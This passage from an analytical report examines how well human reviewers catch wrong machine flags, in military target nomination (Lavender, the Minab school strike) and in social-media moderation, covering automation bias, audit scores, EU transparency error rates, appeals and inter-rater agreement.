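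*Rubber-stamping* means approving flags without a check that could change the outcome. An officer who distrusts the software can still rubber-stamp its nominations if superiors leave no time or authority to reject them. The voice check that officers described for Lavender could remove a woman from the list but not a wrongly listed man, so his listing was rubber-stamped. An analyst with automation bias, by contrast, may read the whole file carefully but explain away whatever doesn't fit the flag.

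The remedies also differ, because training might make an analyst more sceptical but won't help one who has been ordered to accept the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues similarly blame the organisation, rather than the individual operator's bias, when standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The catch rate covers only errors of commission. An officer who assumes that a building is safe to hit because a no-strike warning did not appear has made an error of omission.

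People can also distrust a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and substituted their own wrong one. Making reviewers more suspicious of software could help them catch more wrong flags, but it could also produce more errors of this kind.

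### When the software is usually right

In visual search, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. A familiar example of this *low-prevalence effect* is the search for weapons in X-rayed luggage. Searchers who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and require stronger evidence before they report something.

Reviewers rarely see a wrong flag. At 21 seconds per item, the pace of the London TikTok moderators, a reviewer sees one about every three and a half minutes if precision is 90%, and about every 35 minutes if it is 99%. At 72 seconds per nomination and 99% precision, a reviewer sees a wrong nomination about every two hours.

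This would happen even to a reviewer who had no opinion of the software. People also learn to trust a system that keeps being right, while occasional failures remind them to check. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

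Better software can therefore lead to less improvement than its precision suggests. Take the reviewers from the first example, who catch half the wrong flags from software with 90% precision and leave 5.5% of approved items wrong. An upgrade raises precision to 94%. The reviewers come to trust it, so they now reject only 10% of the wrong flags and 1% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 flags, they approve about 985, of which 54 are wrong. That is 5.5% again. The upgrade has saved some correct flags from rejection, but the share of mistakes among the approved items hasn't moved, and if the army also uses the faster process to strike more targets, the number of mistakes goes up. (The drop from 50% to 10% is an assumption chosen to make the point. Nobody has published a catch rate for Maven or Lavender, before or after an upgrade.)

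### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

Kahn and colleagues measured deference in future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take an online test, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people who had taken the same test in a 2022 survey in nine countries. All 702 were 25 or younger and had some university education.

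Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and told participants either that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still going on. Everyone did ten rounds, but the analysis of automation bias covers only the five easier ones, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

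When an algorithm gave wrong advice, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and members of the public did so in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. The paper also gives raw figures of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, which are lower because they also count rounds with correct advice.

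The cadets' 8.3% seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the wrong advice, so it can't be converted into a catch rate of nearly 92%. A cadet who called a friendly aircraft hostile, and then received the same answer from the algorithm, had nothing to switch and would have counted as not following the advice. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easy rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which makes roughly 519 easy rounds with advice. The paper's count is 516, so it can't have left out many.

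The test also made independent judgment easy. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the flag first. The advice was also as likely to be wrong as right, so no cadet saw a long run of correct advice. Both differences probably made the cadets perform better than they would in a live queue.

Some of the public's switching may have been reasonable, since a person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. In the practice rounds, the public chose correctly between two answers 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the cadets did so 77% of the time. But the gap in switching between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill doesn't seem to explain all of it.

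Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers had described the source as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and it mattered little whether the source was an algorithm or a person. The public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's quality. In real life that is a good habit if the description is true. But in this experiment the source described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were responding to the description and not to a difference in accuracy. That makes the result more worrying than the paper suggests. Well-trained analysts may check a targeting system less if a commander tells them it has passed its tests, and whether that is wise depends entirely on how good the tests were.

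### Video ads with the flags shown and hidden

A commercial study from November 2026 describes a process more like a review queue. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) explain how their company, Anoki, checks 15-second product ads made by generative AI. Other AI models look for faults in each ad, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers or a garbled label, and show their findings to a human reviewer, who must give each one a thumbs up or a thumbs down before submitting the review.

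Five employees reviewed 120 ads with the findings on screen, and two people then reviewed 60 of those ads with the findings hidden. The majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were shown, compared with an average of 26% when they were hidden. One person saw the same ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

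Reviewers who saw the findings took longer, with a median of 4.1 minutes against 2.9 for those who didn't, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the findings were hidden, reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes still marked only 35% of scenes, while the majority of those who saw the findings marked 65% on the same ads.

The machine's findings more than doubled the number of faults people reported. This could be a success, because product faults are subtle and a pointer helps people see them, or it could be automation bias. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody had independently established which scenes in these ads were faulty. For the same reason, the study gives no catch rate, though its figures can be used to set some limits on it.

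Reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings. People also labelled a separate set of 120 scenes without seeing the machine's output. The machine flagged 56 of these scenes, but only 26 of those were faulty, a precision of 46%. If that precision held in the main study, 54 of every 100 findings were wrong. Reviewers rejected 25 of every 100, so they would have caught at most 46% of the wrong findings.

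But Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the main study probably had more faulty scenes, because the machine flagged 70% of them, against 47% in the labelled set. If the machine caught the same share of faults and misfired on the same share of clean scenes in both sets, its precision in the main study was about 84%. Accepting 75% of the findings would then be compatible with catching every wrong flag, or none. (These calculations are not in the paper, and they treat each finding as one flagged scene.)

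By contrast, the same reviewers, using the same buttons, rejected 153 of 187 flags for mispronounced words, or 82%. In a labelled set from an earlier version of the narration, 31% of these flags were correct. At that rate, the reviewers must have rejected at least 74% of the wrong flags, even if they also rejected every correct one. They were evidently able to reject the machine's flags when they could check them for themselves. Anyone can hear whether a narrator has said "suitcase" properly, but deciding whether a wheel is in the right place means comparing moving pictures with several catalogue photos.

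Acceptance also varied within the product findings, with reviewers accepting 90% of those about garbled text and 61% of those about shape, colour, logo or markings. This suggests that a catch rate averaged over all nominations could mislead in target review. An analyst may reject most wrong labels on vehicles in clear images but very few wrong claims that a man belongs to an armed group, because the analyst can see the vehicle but not the man's membership.

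### Would hiding the flag help?

If seeing the machine's verdict biases reviewers, one remedy is to hide it until they have given their own. The ad study suggests that reviewers may then flag less as they go on. With findings hidden, the reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings on screen, the share that the same person marked stayed between 50% and 61%. This is an exploratory analysis of one person, but fatigue from searching unprompted is a plausible explanation.

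There is little evidence from professional moderators. The closest test is the Snapchat experiment described earlier, in which tags marking supposed violations did not significantly change moderators' accuracy, even on harmless posts. That counts against the idea that any confident-looking flag will sway an experienced reviewer. However, the posts were short English texts, and the moderators could take in all the evidence in a few seconds, much like the listeners who rejected the pronunciation flags.

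Hiding the software's verdict from the reviewer is also harder in a target queue than in an experiment. An item is in the queue because the software nominated it, so the reviewer knows the verdict before opening the file. To hide it, the army would have to mix in items that the software did not nominate. With 90% precision, 1,000 nominations contain 900 real targets, so the army would have to add 800 non-targets for real targets to make up half the queue. The same staff would then have 56% as much time for each item.

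A smaller number of planted items would be enough to measure the catch rate. An army could slip 200 nominations that it knows to be wrong into the normal flow and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 100, the catch rate is 50%, give or take about 7 percentage points. Planted errors would also make wrong flags less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect a little. They would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because an analyst who rejects a barn labelled as a tank may still miss that a phone has changed hands. The army would also have to make certain that no planted nomination reaches a firing unit.

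Such a test needs no new technology. Just Security describes a military AI bill, introduced this year by US Senator Elissa Slotkin, that would require proof that certain systems themselves make no more errors than trained human operators. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require tests of how people and machines work together, and a catch rate would belong in those tests.

### The school in Minab

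Planted errors would reveal little about mistakes that nobody can see in the file. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is the hardest known case of this kind.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* put the dead at 156, including more than 120 children. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

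The Pentagon has investigated the strike but published nothing. When AP (2026) reconstructed the strike in July, there was still no final account of it, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) found the same in late November. The known details come from unnamed officials, satellite images and outside investigators.

The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) said the school was on prewar lists of "verified targets", allegedly because of old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. Nobody involved in the strike saw the note because the systems that held the information were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

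No official finding has publicly attributed the strike to AI. Officials quoted in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. O'Connor, writing eight months later, listed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the reported causes. Without the Pentagon's findings, we can't know what that reliance consisted of or whether it made a difference.

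The case matters for catch rates whether a person or a machine put the school on the list. A conscientious analyst who opened the entry on the morning of the strike would have found a file that said the building belonged to a naval base and an old image that showed it inside the base. Semafor likewise says that people who had only the old information, with no newer image for comparison, would hardly have questioned the site's military label. Spending an hour on that file instead of 20 seconds would not have helped, and approval from a lawyer and a commander who read the same file would not have added any evidence.

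The catch rate is limited because reviewers can catch only the errors visible in the material they have. If *v* is the share of wrong flags with a visible error, and *k* is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, then the catch rate is c = v × k. Suppose that stale or missing information causes 40% of wrong flags, so v = 0.6, and that the reviewer notices 80% of the visible errors. The catch rate is then 48%. A reviewer who noticed every visible error would catch 60%. If 90% of flags were correct and that reviewer rejected 5% of the correct ones (r = 5%), about 4.5% of the approved targets would still be wrong. Training, rest and longer handling times can raise k but not v.

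An analyst could have noticed the error in Minab by comparing old satellite pictures with newer ones, which showed added walls and a separate entrance. There was also a fair amount of public information about a school at the site. The comparison required someone to look outside the file, and Semafor could not establish whether anybody had asked for it.

The latest reporting available to Just Security in the summer indicated that commanders had also bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence before the strike. If so, part of the failure had nothing to do with noticing errors. Overriding a warning to move faster is different from trusting a machine too much, and better-calibrated trust would not have saved the school. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which is consistent with a mix of missed errors and overridden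 warnings.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. An old entry on a target list is such an assumption. A rule that sent back every nomination without a recent image would raise v without requiring reviewers to be more suspicious. It would also have delayed part of a list that Central Command had kept for years, on the day commanders wanted to strike 1,000 targets.

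## What accuracy audits measure

Platforms track reviewers' quality scores, which come from audits. A reviewer can have a high score and still miss most wrong flags. Platforms don't normally publish catch rates, the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch.

### How a platform audits a moderator

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), an investigation for The Verge, describes how accuracy was audited at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook. A moderator there, whom Newton calls Miguel, made about 1,500 decisions a week. For each post he had to decide whether it broke the rules and, if so, which one. To score his accuracy, Facebook picked 50 or 60 of his decisions at random. Another Cognizant employee, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged the same posts, and Facebook's own staff re-checked some of those judgements. If Miguel rightly removed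 a post but chose the wrong reason from the menu, that counted as an error.

Miguel could dispute an error, which moderators called "getting the point back". Cognizant later made this harder by requiring an in-house expert to approve each dispute before the auditor saw it. Moderators could appeal to Facebook as a last resort, but it sometimes took so long to answer that Cognizant had already fired the moderator. Anyone whose score fell below 95% risked being fired. Coaching and a remedial programme came first, though three former moderators said these were often a pretext for getting rid of people. One auditor found angry moderators waiting for him in the car park several times in a year, and began bringing a gun to work.

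*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern business school, includes accounts of similar disputes from former moderators in Dublin and Tampa. Chris Gray, who worked in Dublin, deleted a picture of a baby with closed eyes, limp arms and an adult's foot on its chest because he thought the baby was dead. The auditor thought the picture didn't prove it and wouldn't back down, so Gray got an error and the picture went back up. In Tampa, Clifford Jeudy estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. If that was typical, moderators' final scores depended a good deal on how often they were willing to dispute errors.

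A moderator's weekly score also depended on luck. If a moderator is right 97% of the time and the auditor never makes a mistake, the score would still fall below 95% in about 23% of weeks, because three errors in 55 audited decisions are enough. (This calculation is not Newton's.) Scores for a whole site over several months vary much less by chance.

### The 98% target

Facebook's accuracy target for moderators has varied. Vice once reported that the company aimed for an error rate below 1% on more than ten million posts a week. In early 2019, Cognizant's Phoenix site had a target of 95% and was scoring about 92%. Cognizant's Tampa site scored 92% against a target of 98%, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's summary of a later investigation by The Verge. Barrett found that by 2020 the general goal for moderation sites was 98%. Gray and another Dublin moderator said they lost their jobs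 because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Input, summarising a VICE News report, wrote that moderators were allowed four or five mistakes a month.

The error rate in Barrett's report comes from Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in November 2018 that moderators "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases". Barrett did not measure it independently. Zuckerberg did not give a daily count, but users and software were reporting over three million items a day, so Barrett estimated 300,000 mistakes a day. That estimate assumes a person reviewed every item.

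Barrett also gives an unusual before-and-after account of workload from Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics. At first he had to complete 60 to 80 items a day, with Facebook's own specialists close by to answer questions. After the contractor moved him to another building, his target rose to 350, and he said his new supervisors knew no more about the region than he did, and sometimes less. He said quality fell, typically because hurried moderators left up posts that perhaps should have come down. Because he had also lost the specialists' help, we can't tell how much of the decline came from speed.

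### Error rates in the 2026 European reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish moderation data twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures eight platforms reported for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. These figures describe software, not human reviewers. *Recall* is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software finds.

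| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's software can miss 48% of violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%, because nearly everything on Facebook is harmless. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall finds 520 of them and wrongly flags about 22 harmless posts. That is about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, or 99.95% accuracy. YouTube's software was almost 99% accurate, although it found fewer than two in every thousand violations if the reported recall is right.

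The law is partly responsible. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the law requires platforms to disclose an indicator of accuracy but never defines accuracy. The law also doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so no one can show that a platform missed one.

Precision is more useful here because it gives the share of wrong flags directly, but it depends on what a company counts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which Meta summarized as about one wrong removal in ten. The Instagram figure allows up to 13 wrong removals in 100, while the European figure for a period that includes the same quarter implies three. Both may be right, since the first covers all removals worldwide and the second covers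 only automated moderation in the EU.

An average error rate can also hide a short spike in mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company's rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals.

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor accuracy for one group. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an overturn rate, the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, for the first half of 2025. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram was 4.1%. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged by language from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Every language was above the overall rate, presumably because that rate also covers content other than Facebook posts. Meta cautions that not every restored post was removed by mistake,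 and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

### What appeals add

In the same six months, people in the EU made about 2.25 million complaints about posts that Facebook had removed. Meta restored 786,034 posts, equal to 35% of the number of complaints. The figure was 55% for nudity and 12% for hateful conduct. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions across all platforms since the Act came into force, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

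Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the centre's staff examined the content in about 2,900 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. They disagreed in 52% of disputes where the platform had removed a post and 63% where it had left one up. The centre decided another 7,378 cases for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content, so those decisions don't show whether the platform was right.

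These percentages describe appealed decisions, which are not typical of all decisions, so none of them is an error rate. People who appeal usually believe they have a case, and those who go on to an outside body are probably even more certain.

Appeals can nevertheless set a minimum for the error rate. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta give the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. By the platform's own standard, at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. If the platform had set itself a limit of 3%, it exceeded that limit unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill or new evidence. When few people appeal, the minimum still holds but is low and not very informative.

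The same division for Facebook in the EU gives 786,034 restored posts out of 23.8 million removed, or 3.3%. This is only a rough minimum, because the method requires matching each reversal with its removal, and Facebook removed some of the restored posts in an earlier period.

### Agreement, the rulebook and the facts

A quality score directly measures agreement with an auditor. Miguel complained to Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the score would count his decision as correct, even though the rulebook forbids the sale.

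A decision can also follow the rules and be factually wrong. In the dispute over the baby, the auditor may have applied Facebook's standard of evidence correctly, and the baby in the picture may still have been dead. Neither the auditor nor Gray could find out whether it was, because they had only the picture.

Auditors are badly placed to notice this kind of mistake. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, they share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they audit, so they are likely to share its blind spots. The paper cites a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5 to 10% of its draft opinions for quality review. Ames and colleagues found in 2019 that the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back after a further appeal, so the internal reviewers evidently weren't catching the problems that the next level objected to.

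Accuracy audits measure whether reviewers followed the rules. That is adequate for many moderation decisions, because whether a post is hate speech depends largely on how the platform defines hate speech. But a target nomination depends on a factual claim, for instance that a man belongs to an armed group or that a building is a barracks. In the voice check that officers described for Lavender, an auditor with the same recording would have heard the same man and found that the reviewer had followed the procedure, so the quality score would be 100% even if every man on the list were a civilian.

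### How to score 90% without looking

Even a perfect auditor can produce a misleading score. With *p* for precision, *c* for the catch rate and *r* for the share of correct flags that the reviewer rejects, as before:

quality score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

Suppose 90% of flags are correct. A reviewer who approves everything catches no wrong flags (*c* = 0), rejects no correct ones (*r* = 0), and scores 90%. To reach 98% without rejecting any correct flags, the reviewer needs 0.9 + 0.1*c* = 0.98, so *c* = 0.8. Catching 80% of the wrong flags instead of none therefore raises the score by eight points.

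The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of precision.

| Precision | Score for approving everything | Catch rate needed to score 98%, with no wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 98% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | Already above 98% |

As the software improves, reviewers can meet the accuracy target with less effort, and eventually careful review lowers their scores. If 99% of the software's flags are correct, a careful reviewer who catches half of the wrong flags and rejects 2% of the correct ones scores 97.5% and misses the target, while a colleague who approves everything without looking scores 99%. An employer that based bonuses on this score would reward reviewers for approving flags without checking them.

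A middling score is also hard to interpret. If 90% of flags are correct, a score of 92% could belong to a reviewer who catches 20% of the wrong flags and never rejects a correct one, or to one who catches every wrong flag but rejects about 9% of the correct ones. An army would want to know which reviewer it had, because the first would approve 80% of the wrongly flagged targets.

Nobody has published what share of the flagged posts reviewed at Phoenix or Tampa broke the rules, but in a queue full of user reports, most posts may be harmless. A Phoenix employee told Newton, with his boss beside him, that most of what he saw was mild. If 90% of the posts in a queue are harmless, a moderator can score 90% for accuracy by clicking "ignore" every time.

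Auditors should therefore score wrong flags separately and report two figures, the catch rate and the share of correct flags that reviewers reject. This takes a larger sample, because a weekly audit of 55 decisions contains only five or six wrong flags at 90% precision. To estimate a catch rate to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs about 96 wrong flags, which means auditing about 960 decisions, or 9,600 if precision is 99%. Pooling several reviewers' decisions makes these numbers easier to reach. Planting errors, as described earlier, requires far fewer audited decisions because the auditor already knows which flags are wrong.

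### The sample check on Lavender

The 10% error rate that officers gave +972 Magazine for Lavender came from an audit. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff manually checked "several hundred" randomly chosen names for affiliation with Hamas, and after seeing the result the army authorised sweeping use of the system's lists. (The IDF, as noted earlier, denies using a system that identifies militants.)

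The magazine gives no exact sample size. If the sample was 300 names, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3.4 percentage points, so between 6.6% and 13.4% of the names would be wrong. On a list of 37,000 people, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 errors. A sample of 800 would narrow the range to about 2,900 to 4,500. These are this report's calculations, not the army's or the magazine's.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It is calculated as if the checkers were always right, but we don't know what they looked at or whether they could see Lavender's rating while they worked. If they had much the same data as the software, they would have missed some of the same mistakes. If they noticed only two-thirds of the wrong names, an observed error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 15%, or 5,550 people.

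The check took place once, early in the war, so it didn't cover names added later, including any from days when the army lowered its threshold. It also measured whether a person belonged to Hamas, so it would miss cases where the rating was right about a man who had since given his phone to his brother.

Lavender's average error rate could also conceal differences between groups similar to those at Facebook, where overturn rates varied fourfold between languages. If 30 of the 300 sampled names were police officers or civil defence workers, the margin of error for that group would widen to about 11 percentage points at the same error rate.

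The sample measured the software's precision, not what human reviewers added, but according to the officers, its result became a reason to ask less of those reviewers. Platforms have made a similar change. Agarwal and colleagues write that software now decides nearly every eligible case unless the law requires a person to, and that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring quality. That can be a sensible use of staff when a mistake takes down somebody's post for a few hours. For a list of people to kill, a 90% result is an argument for more individual review, because about one name in ten is wrong and the result doesn't identify which.

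### What happens after a strike

To audit nominations against the facts, an army would need to learn after the strike what the target really was. It can sometimes do this for objects. If a supposed ammunition store keeps exploding after the bomb hits, the nomination was probably right, and wreckage may show whether a vehicle was a rocket launcher or a lorry.

Nominations of people are harder to verify because a picture of a collapsed house doesn't show whether the man inside belonged to an armed group. Intercepted calls or the group's death notices may settle the question later, but his absence from both proves little. The assessment can also become circular if assessors take the label from the nomination and record a dead militant. The strike then appears to confirm the software's output, and the record may later be used as training data.

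Investigations of civilian harm are better at finding mistakes, though they usually begin only when somebody reports one. A count of civilian deaths cannot replace a count of wrong nominations, because a strike on a correctly identified commander may also kill his neighbours, and investigators may never hear of a strike on a wrongly identified house if it was empty and nobody died.

Confirmed misidentifications, like successful appeals, can still set a minimum for the error rate. In the earlier example, reviewers approve 905 of 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrongly. If the army strikes all 905 and investigators later confirm ten misidentifications, at least 1.1% of the strikes hit a wrong target. The true figure is 5.5%, but nobody could calculate that from the ten confirmed cases. If investigators confirm none, the army learns almost nothing about its error rate.

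Rejected nominations leave even less evidence, because there is no strike to assess. Some of those people or sites may turn up in later intelligence, but an army generally can't learn from its strikes how many correct nominations its reviewers rejected.

### No one to appeal

In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint from a user whose post or account it had acted on. It can decide this quickly partly because the user starts the process and the post still exists. Targeting has no such complaint process for the person targeted, and a relative who complains after a strike can at best get an explanation or compensation.

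Without appeals, the army also loses information, because the person flagged may be the only one who knows why the flag is wrong. A user can explain that a slur was a joke between friends. A man whom Lavender had marked could have explained that his brother now had the phone, a fact missing from the reviewer's file. In the terms used for the Minab school, an appeal raises *v*, the share of wrong flags with an error that a reviewer can see. An officer assigned to argue against each nomination might recover some of this information, but only from intelligence the army already had or could collect.

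One practice of the European dispute bodies would carry over more easily. When a platform fails to supply the content in time, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default, as it did in most of its cases. An army could likewise refuse any nomination if the reviewer cannot open the underlying evidence. The treaty rule that a person must be treated as a civilian in case of doubt already lends some support to this practice.

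## Agreement between reviewers

*Reliability* is the degree to which different reviewers reach the same decision on the same item, whether or not it is correct. High reliability does not prove accuracy, because two officers who approve every nomination agree 100% of the time even if 10% of the nominations are wrong. Low reliability does show that some decisions are wrong when the question has a right answer, because if one officer approves a nomination and another rejects it, one of them must be mistaken.

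### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is usually high when most items get the same answer. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of items and make the same decision on 90% of all items. If they approved items at random at those rates, both would approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

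Out of 1,000 items, these reviewers both approve 850, both reject 50 and split on the other 100. Their agreement rate is 90%, but when one of them rejects an item, the other approves it half the time.

The two officers who approve everything agree 100% of the time, but chance agreement is also 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero and can't be calculated. This is reasonable, since their decisions provide no evidence that they can tell one nomination from another.

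*Fleiss' kappa* is a similar measure for three or more reviewers. By convention, researchers call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, so comparisons between types of content are rough.

### How often moderators agree

Platforms seldom publish figures for agreement among their own moderators, so most of the evidence comes from trained raters and volunteers. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues recruited 36 people to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three native speakers independently judged each tweet under Twitter's policy at the time. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two much smaller audits of volunteer moderators on Reddit, where each community has its own moderators and rules.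 One audit, from 2019, reports a kappa for agreement.

| Decision | Items | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet hateful, merely offensive or neither? | 360,000 | 0.47 (0.36 in Spanish, 0.65 in Turkish) | Tonneau and colleagues |
| Is the hateful tweet violent? | 1,376 | 0.67 | Tonneau and colleagues |
| Is it adult content? | 200,000 | 0.71 | Tonneau and colleagues |
| Is it a scam? | 200,000 | 0.25 | Tonneau and colleagues |
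| Does the Reddit comment break the community's rules? | 222 | 0.46 | Koshy and colleagues |

The Twitter figures are averages across eight languages. Raw agreement on scams was above 97%, but mostly because scams are rare. With a kappa of 0.25, and assuming each rater marks 1% of tweets as scams, two raters reading the same 10,000 tweets would each mark 100 but have only about 26 in common. People agree much more often about pornography, which they can usually recognise from the post itself, than about whether a stranger intends to cheat somebody.

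In the other Reddit audit, two moderators disagreed on 13% of 134 comments. In the two audits, moderators' new judgements differed from what had happened to the comments 26% and 28% of the time.

Moderation logs cover far more decisions but measure disagreement less directly. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities. About one action in seven belonged to a case in which at least two moderators, human or automated, had made conflicting decisions. Many of these disputes were people correcting crude software, such as a filter that removed a harmless comment because it contained the word "europoor". The paper gives two figures for the share of disputes that involved a bot, 46% and 87%, which are hard to reconcile.

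Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Moderators rarely disputed decisions about formatting, links or spam. The log can't show how often moderators would have disagreed about posts that only one of them opened. A moderator told Koshy and colleagues that the rest of the team very rarely even knows about a colleague's decision.

### The Pakistani parliament speech

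In May 2023 a Pakistani politician told parliament that the country would not heal until public officials, including himself, were hanged. He compared this to what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods. A small news outlet posted a video of the speech on Facebook, where people shared it about 20,000 times.

Between June and September, Meta's software flagged one video 45 times. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's hardest moderation decisions, says front-line reviewers examined only two of the 45 reports. The first reviewer found no violation, but the second decided the video broke the rule against inciting violence. The outlet that posted it belonged to a programme that gives some accounts an extra review, so the video stayed up while Meta's policy and subject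 experts looked at it. They agreed with the first reviewer, and so did the Board.

Meta's internal guidance already had an exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat, so the reviewers' disagreement wasn't due to a missing rule. But to apply the exception with confidence, a reviewer had to recognise that the politician was speaking figuratively. The Oversight Board reached that conclusion after consulting experts on Pakistani politics and language, which a front-line reviewer normally can't do.

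### Why reviewers disagree

Vague rules are one cause of disagreement, and more detail can help. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts from the Palestine-Israel conflict. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion of what Facebook should remove. Written rules probably explain much of the difference, though the annotators were also answering a different question.

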